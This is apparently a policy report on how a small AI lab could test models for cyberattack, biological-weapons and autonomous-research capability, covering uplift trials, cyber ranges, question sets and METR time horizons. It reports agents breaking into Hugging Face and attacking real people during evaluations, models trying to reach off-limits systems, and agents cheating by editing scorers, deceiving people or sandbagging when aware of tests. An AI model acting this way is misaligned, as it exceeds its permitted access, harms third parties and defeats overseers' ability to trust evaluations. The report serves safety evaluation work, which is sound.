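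Most of the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder sequences, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant.

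These results are weak evidence that the models gave no help. If the two tiers were about the same size, each comparison had around forty people on each side, too few to reliably distinguish a difference in completion rates of less than about 20 points from chance. A gain of 18 points would fall below that threshold but would matter a great deal if it were real. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured how much help ordinary users could get, but an open-weight lab needs to know how much people could get after removing the safeguards.

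The report lists ten authors, and the trial ran for about five months. Participants each had eight hours to work on the challenges, so the trial used up to about 1,250 hours of their time, not counting recruitment, supervision and analysis. RAND published the results in late May 2026, four months after the last participants finished.

By then they were out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent did the work that the earlier participants had done themselves with help from a chatbot.

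If an agent completes an attack from a simple prompt, a novice who can install the agent can probably get the same result, so a lab has little reason to spend months confirming it with an uplift trial. A trial is still useful when a model fails alone but might supply the one step that a person is missing.

In the follow-up, one model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning about incomplete repairs after real attacks. It also means that engineers must fully reset the system between evaluation runs, or the later scores will be too high.

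### Why harder tests are scarce

Models can outgrow a test faster than people can build the next one. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

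Tests also become less reliable when their answers are public. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write an exploit for a known vulnerability, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Using recently disclosed vulnerabilities is a relatively cheap way to make a new test, but each set becomes less reliable once developers train on data from those months.

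Testing with unpublished vulnerabilities avoids that problem but costs much more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked EquiStamp, a third-party evaluator, for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious zero-days. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about zero-days on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

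Twenty unreported vulnerabilities, the number in OpenAI's replacement set, would cost $1 million to $2 million, and any of them could lose its value as soon as somebody else reported it. The buyer would also have to decide how long to keep quiet about a weakness that leaves real users exposed. One frontier company suggested to Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead, which would save the money but put other people's systems at risk.

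Defended networks also make tests harder. Sperisen and colleagues recommend ranges with people who can detect and respond to an attack, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A lab would have to employ or contract a capable security team to defend against its own model, probably for several runs.

### Keeping the test contained

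In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 after setting new security requirements.

OpenAI later simulated similar test conditions to see whether its models would try to target off-limits systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The simulation used the hardest tasks, so the 56% figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but evaluators use difficult tasks to find a model's limits.

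In August, AISI, whose main business is testing, reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI could resume most of its evaluation work only around the beginning of October.

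AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Two of the conditions for adequate testing, strong elicitation and secure handling, therefore conflict. A lab that cuts off the internet may underestimate what the model can do, but a lab that leaves it on needs people who can watch the model and stop it. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so even with automated monitoring to reduce the work, somebody would have to be on call for nearly two days.

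A small lab is also less able to recover from an incident. The engineers who would repair the test environment probably also keep the training cluster running, and a two-week pause could stop most of the company's technical work.

### What a small lab could build, rent or borrow

A lab with one or two good security engineers could build its own set of short tasks. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, already supports simple tasks, and contractors could write a few private ones whose answers are not online. The engineers could also copy OpenAI's approach and collect vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends, though they would need to update the collection for each new model.

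Ghanem describes another method that suits a small team. An expert picks a hard task, works through it with the model, and counts the hints the model needs. This doesn't produce a score the lab can compare with others, but it can show how close the model came to solving the task alone.

The lab should rent its ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, which the company hosts and manages, as well as custom ones. The ready-made scenarios have known routes to completion, so in that respect they are closer to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy. The company's claim that current models struggle with long attack chains is no longer true of the strongest models.

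Such ranges may still suit a developer behind the frontier. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on its cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. If the gap stays between six and ten months, an open-weight model released at the end of 2026 would be roughly as capable as Mythos Preview was in the spring, when it completed The Last Ones in some of its attempts. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match that jump in capability. A lab in this position should still be prepared for its model to complete the range.

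The lab would have to hire a company such as Irregular or XBOW to test whether its models can find vulnerabilities in real software, because a credible test needs more specialists than the lab could reasonably employ. It would still need its own security engineer to judge whether the targets and elicitation were good enough to justify ruling out a dangerous capability.

A lab can have its model tested on a hardened range like Zero Energy only if a government agrees to run the test. AISI expects to test frontier models from other labs, and in July 2026 it worked with CAISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The institutes choose what to test and when, so a small lab can request a test but can't safely rely on getting one when it schedules a release.

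Most labs of one hundred people can't run an uplift trial as large as RAND's. Such a lab can first test whether its model completes attacks as an agent, with safeguards removed and only simple instructions. If the model fails, the lab can compare it with the models in RAND's trial. But that trial couldn't rule out a sizeable benefit to novices, so the lab should report that it hasn't ruled out its model helping human attackers.

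## Testing for biological weapons capability

Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence of biological weapons capability. They ask the model expert-level questions, set it planning and design tasks on a computer, and occasionally study what people can do in a laboratory with its help. A lab can test cyberattack capability directly by letting its model attack something, but the equivalent test in biology would still need a person to do the laboratory work, and success would mean making a weapon.

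### Questions written by experts

Question sets are the cheapest source of evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used several of the main ones. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting of complex virology procedures. Other sets cover practical work with human pathogens and general molecular biology. In all of these, the model must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely works. LAB-Bench tests broader research skills, such as reading figures, and includes the ProtocolQA questions from the screening example.

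Writing such questions takes many hours of specialists' time, so a small lab would use existing sets. A co-author of the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), put the cost of VCT at about $400,000 and of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million.

Question sets are now too easy for the strongest models. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that develops these tests, had a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model beat every expert score on SecureBio's question sets.

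A high score on questions written by experts doesn't show that the model would help a novice. Experts use the right technical terms and know which details matter. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

### Planning and design tasks

In the next kind of test, the model has to complete a piece of work. One set used by Zhang and colleagues includes coding tasks with simulated laboratory equipment. Another, Long-Form Virology, is a multi-stage design problem that evaluators mark against a guide. Anthropic uses similar virology tasks and tests whether a model can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

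Agent tasks test whether a model can keep a long plan consistent, which single questions can't do. Nobody carries out the plan, so the tasks don't establish whether it would work. The results are also harder to interpret. For example, SecureBio called GPT-5.5's results on its agent tasks strong but less conclusive than the model's results on the question sets.

Refusals can badly distort the scores. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on Long-Form Virology, two refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. Removing a model's safeguards may not eliminate refusals. Anthropic found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on hazardous biology tasks.

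### Novices at computers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether AI helps people with little or no experience of biological experiments. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and ordinary internet search. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

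Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, after statistical adjustment. The study's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On the VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but they also had more time, up to 90 minutes per question compared with 15 to 30 for the experts.

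AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key research paper, so there was less for the AI to find.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This measure is rough because it depends on what people chose to mention and how other AI models classified their comments, but it is still a poor result for the safeguards of 2025.

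At the study's pay rates of $28 and $50 an hour, paying the participants would have cost roughly $44,000 if they had all used their full time. A small lab could afford that. But the models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help, including on the molecular biology questions, where the models scored 49% alone compared with 25% for novices using them. A lab short of staff would learn more, for less money, by testing its model directly.

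### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest public evidence about practical skill comes from a trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

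The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use AI. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using AI. The models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4), Google (Gemini 2.5) and OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the study's last weeks. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges.

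The five tasks were proxies for the skills someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task.

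| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring very small volumes) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (keeping human cells growing) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (making a harmless virus) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification (measuring genetic material) | 7% | 10% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

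The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. The difference in cell culture success narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of whom succeeded with AI and 63% without, although Hong and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the later tasks were broken into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

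The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect because fewer participants succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 7% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

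Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year, according to METR. Based on average attendance, participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, some eighteen times the maximum in RAND's cyber trial. Active Site needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels, with separate rooms for the two groups, as well as an ethics board, a biosafety committee, safety officers and an independent statistician. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the trial.

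A lab of one hundred people could not run a trial like this between training a model and releasing it. Developers usually have days or a few weeks to decide whether to release a model, and four frontier models came out while this trial was running. The co-author from METR proposes testing several models together in a trial about twice a year, and using the results to check the cheaper tests. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little, and a small lab could reasonably pay for a place in a shared trial.

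### Why the two studies differ

AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer but had no clear effect on whether they finished the laboratory work. Small samples explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because a threefold gain is outside the plausible range for AI's effect on a typical laboratory task.

The studies measured different things. Participants at a computer could score full marks by copying a correct answer from the model, while those in the laboratory had to carry out the steps by hand, notice when something had gone wrong, and repeat this over several days. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn some techniques better by watching. The main measure also required participants to succeed at three difficult tasks in a row, so help with one made little difference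 if they failed another.

Lack of manual skill explains only part of the laboratory result. In the cloning task, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with access to AI sent in their first requests sooner but were no quicker to request the right materials. The models dated from mid-2025, and better ones would probably make these errors less often, so an AI lab with a late-2026 model shouldn't assume that the result still holds.

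Participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though sharing a photograph is an obvious way to get help with a failed experiment. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

Even if such a trial found a large effect, an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and materials, avoid detection, and produce and use something dangerous. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' estimate that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a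 human-caused outbreak. This estimate is informed opinion, and the same pool of forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate in Hong and colleagues' trial.

Neither study examined trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). A trial with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

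### How large developers reach a judgement

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

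For the lower threshold, Anthropic ran the VCT, the long virology tasks and the test of DNA suppliers' checks. It wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did, as it had with earlier models.

Anthropic did make a finding on the higher threshold, and concluded that the model falls short. Several kinds of outside help went into this:

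- Panels of internal and external specialists planned scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped.
- Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates worked with AI experts for 16 hours on defences against engineered pathogens. Independent specialists marked the results.
- Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked with Anthropic on two automated tests, one of modelling and designing genetic sequences and one of predicting how sequences behave. The first had a human baseline of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

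Much of the conclusion depends on the specialists' opinions. The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third scored it 0. Anthropic also cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. These reasons are sensible, but a lab that could afford only one chemist might have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it hired.

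OpenAI has a similar practice at its "High" threshold, which concerns help for novices. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI adopted the "High" safeguards while stating that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated all three models in that family the same way, including the cheapest. By contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, met the "High" threshold in the company's tests but fell short of "Critical".

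Large developers therefore no longer wait for proof at the lower threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, they also have less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic says in its card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place, and may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model released in June 2026, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic could compare Sonnet 5 with stronger models of its own that it had already studied closely, but a small lab usually has no such models.

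### Assuming the capability is present

A small lab can take the same precaution by treating its model as able to help a novice, skipping the laboratory trial, and spending the money on safeguards. This also protects it from relying on a false negative, which is a serious danger here because a test that finds no such ability proves little.

The safeguards take a lot of work, however. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists classifiers that check exchanges as they happen, controls over who gets exemptions, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, threat monitoring, rapid responses to new attacks, and security against theft of the model's weights. METR's co-author thinks that recent classifiers like these probably took teams of software engineers months to build, and advises companies to start before a trial shows the need. A small lab that decides to add such safeguards a week before launch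 will have to delay the launch.

Training the model to refuse is cheaper but not enough on its own. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models, which combine their own refusals with outside filters, refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise treats the model's resistance to manipulation as one layer of protection and classifiers as another.

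A lab can save effort by blocking more biology queries than necessary. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmless and dangerous requests can look alike. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had cut the blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A small company that sells a coding model could probably keep a crude block permanently and lose few customers. To sell to biologists, it would need a more precise filter and a way of vetting them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such an arrangement, in which everyone can use the guarded version and approved organisations can apply for the other.

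This approach doesn't work for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the lab can't withdraw the model. METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials has the same limit, because it depends on the developer being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a dangerous capability. If a lab that publishes weights assumes its model has the capability, it has a reason to keep the model on its own servers.

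If the lab still wants to publish its model's weights, it has two main alternatives, both weaker than they sound. It could remove hazardous biology from the training data, a safeguard that stays with the weights, but it would have to decide on this before training and then test whether other people could teach the model the missing material. It could also argue that its model is no better at biology than the ones in Active Site's trial. Those models had no classifiers, so the comparison is fairer to an open model than most. But the participants used them through ordinary chat interfaces, with no further training or specialised tools, and the trial couldn't rule out that the models doubled participants' success rate. The argument also wouldn't work for a model close to the frontier of late 2026, which would be too capable.

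### Scarce expertise and hazardous material

A small lab can hire engineers to run question sets, but it will find it much harder to hire a virologist who has done the relevant work, knows where people usually fail, and can tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible. It needs at least one such person, on staff or under a long contract, to choose the tests and challenge the results. It also needs several more for short periods, because specialists disagree and nobody knows every field. Experience with real weapons programmes is rarer still and is found mostly in governments.

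METR's co-author found that trials were limited mainly by a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, and less by money. Running a trial involves recruiting participants, obtaining approvals, stocking the laboratory and keeping the two groups apart for weeks. These skills have little to do with training models, so a small lab has no reason to build a team that has them.

The lab also doesn't need to keep dangerous pathogens or toxins. Active Site used cells free of human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease, and it avoided choosing tasks that together formed a hazardous process. Anthropic's exercise with Frontier Design Group instead used a defensive task that required similar expertise.

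When specialists spend days planning catastrophic scenarios with a model, they produce transcripts that could help an attacker, and the version of the model without refusals is itself a hazard. A company with few security staff is a bad place to store such transcripts. An outside evaluator can keep the questions, answers and scenarios on its own systems and give the lab scores and a written judgement. The lab's biologist should still be able to read the transcripts there, to check what a low score means.

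## Testing for autonomy and automated AI research

Developers test for autonomy partly because they worry that agents might work for days towards something nobody asked for, on computers nobody knows they are using. They also worry that models will take over much of AI research and greatly speed it up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a scenario in which many years of progress at the current rate take months. Governments and developers would then have much less time to notice a new danger and respond.

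A model could start acting autonomously or automating AI research before its release, because the developer's own staff are usually the first to use it as an agent. This applies to small labs too, because if models learn to do research, a shortage of researchers will no longer hold back a company like Safe Superintelligence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

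METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

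METR then gives the model a scaffold, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. A computer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives exactly one half when *t* equals *h*.

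Suppose a lab has sixty tasks, ten at each of six lengths, and runs its model six times on each task. The results below are invented.

| Human time | Successes out of 60 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 53 | 88% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 49 | 82% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 39 | 65% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 11 | 18% | 20% |

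In the best fit, *h* is almost exactly 8 hours and *k* is very close to 1. When *k* is 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*), so the model's chance of success on a two-hour task is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of only 2 hours.

An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to mean that the model can run by itself for eight hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Eight hours is the time a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, would need, and somebody who already knew the project would need less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third,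 and had mixed results on the rest.

### How much the human times matter

If people needed only half as long as the lab in the example thought, the model's horizon would be four hours instead of eight. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to see how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An eight-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about three and a half to eighteen hours.

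The growth rate was much more stable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't alter the trend. This is reassuring for forecasters, but a lab deciding whether a model is above a threshold needs an accurate estimate of that model's level.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A lab that saw an early model make the first jump would be wrong to expect the second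 to happen as quickly.

A test suite can also provide less independent evidence than its number of tasks suggests. The suite METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, which METR (2026) grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. A model that fails one task in a family will often fail the others for the same reason.

### The findings of November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

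METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Within weeks the larger suite was barely enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly everything, this estimate depends on only a handful of long tasks. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

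According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new tasks extend the range, but most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Beyond that point, comparing a model with those people can't show how much further it has improved.

Work that depends on judgement is harder still to measure. METR's Matt Putz called it "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard METR wanted, but now Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

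Developers' own data show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what models can do. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated the time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

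Naam is right that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to ordinary office work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But a lab shouldn't use the lower figures to rule out a dangerous capability. Employees who hand a model a job and move on make little effort to draw out its full ability. Someone determined to get long autonomous work out of the model would try harder and would also choose tasks that suit it.

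### The price of longer tasks

To get a human baseline for a task, a lab must pay people for the time they take to complete it. The Stanford project mentioned earlier paid security experts about $200 an hour. At that rate, timing three people costs $4,800 for an eight-hour task and $16,200 for a 27-hour one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and tasks at the limit of the best models will take a person about 270 hours. Three baselines for one such task would cost about $160,000.

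Those figures assume that everyone succeeds. If half the people fail or give up, the lab must pay for twice as many attempts. People are more likely to fail or give up when an attempt takes almost seven working weeks, and few good engineers can take that much time away from their jobs. By the time they finished, the frontier would have advanced by nearly half a doubling.

Estimating the human times costs much less, and METR has mostly used estimates for its newest tasks, but this introduces the uncertainty described above. Being behind the frontier helps a small lab only a little. At the current pace of progress, a model four months behind the best one needs test tasks a little under half as long as the best one does.

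### From RE-Bench to open-ended research

Software tasks cover only part of AI research, so METR also built tests of research engineering. RE-Bench, published in November 2024, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. The score depends on how good the result is. To provide a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, which took almost 570 hours in total.

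The best agents of the time outscored the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the agents with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents improved quickly at first but gained less from extra time than the experts did, which suggested that they couldn't yet sustain a research project.

METR later included RE-Bench in its time-horizon suite. Eight-hour problems are now too short to test the strongest models, and no single benchmark has replaced RE-Bench. In MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June notes that agents could already complete such tasks that would take people weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges,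 which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were much weaker where they needed strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to anticipate an opponent.

Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds people up. METR ran randomised trials in which software developers worked with or without AI. Experienced open-source developers were slower with the models of early 2025 and appeared to be faster with later ones. However, in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR judged that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks they most expected AI to speed up, which would make the measured benefit too small. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer showed how much they were getting done. A small lab running this trial on its own engineers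 would have the same problems and fewer participants.

### Cheating and test awareness

An agent that can't do a task may still pass, for example by editing the program that scores its work or by finding and copying a stored answer. In evidence METR gathered in early 2026, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete the work or appear to. In some apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks, the agent had cheated.

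Cheats matter most on the longest tasks, where a few can change the result a lot. Suppose reviewers in the worked example find that eight of the 20 successes on 16-hour tasks were cheats, and eight of the 11 on 32-hour tasks. Removing just these 16 of the 203 successes lowers the horizon from about 8 hours to about 6, and the success rate on the 32-hour tasks from 18% to 5%. Discarding cheats can also hide a danger, since an agent that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill. The lab should record those runs separately.

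METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people look for others by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. They also check whether the model ran out of tokens. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of this review and partly because tasks and infrastructure break.

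Test awareness also makes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, harder to rule out. According to METR's winter report, AI systems typically know when they are being tested and can behave better because of it. They might also hold back on capability tests, so reviewers have to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test or chose to fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The same review found many cases of cheating.

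METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results weren't misleading. An evaluator who sees only the model's behaviour can't tell how the developer trained it, so trust in even an ordinary capability score depends partly on information from inside the company.

### Two assessments from inside the companies

That dependence is greater in tests of whether a company's agents could escape its control or whether AI is speeding up its research. The answers depend on how staff use the models, what the agents can access, and what the company's unreleased models can do. Two METR assessments in 2026 relied on internal evidence of this kind.

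For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used those models. METR also drew on six benchmarks, the eight open-ended challenges, public information and reports of agents misbehaving. It assessed what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

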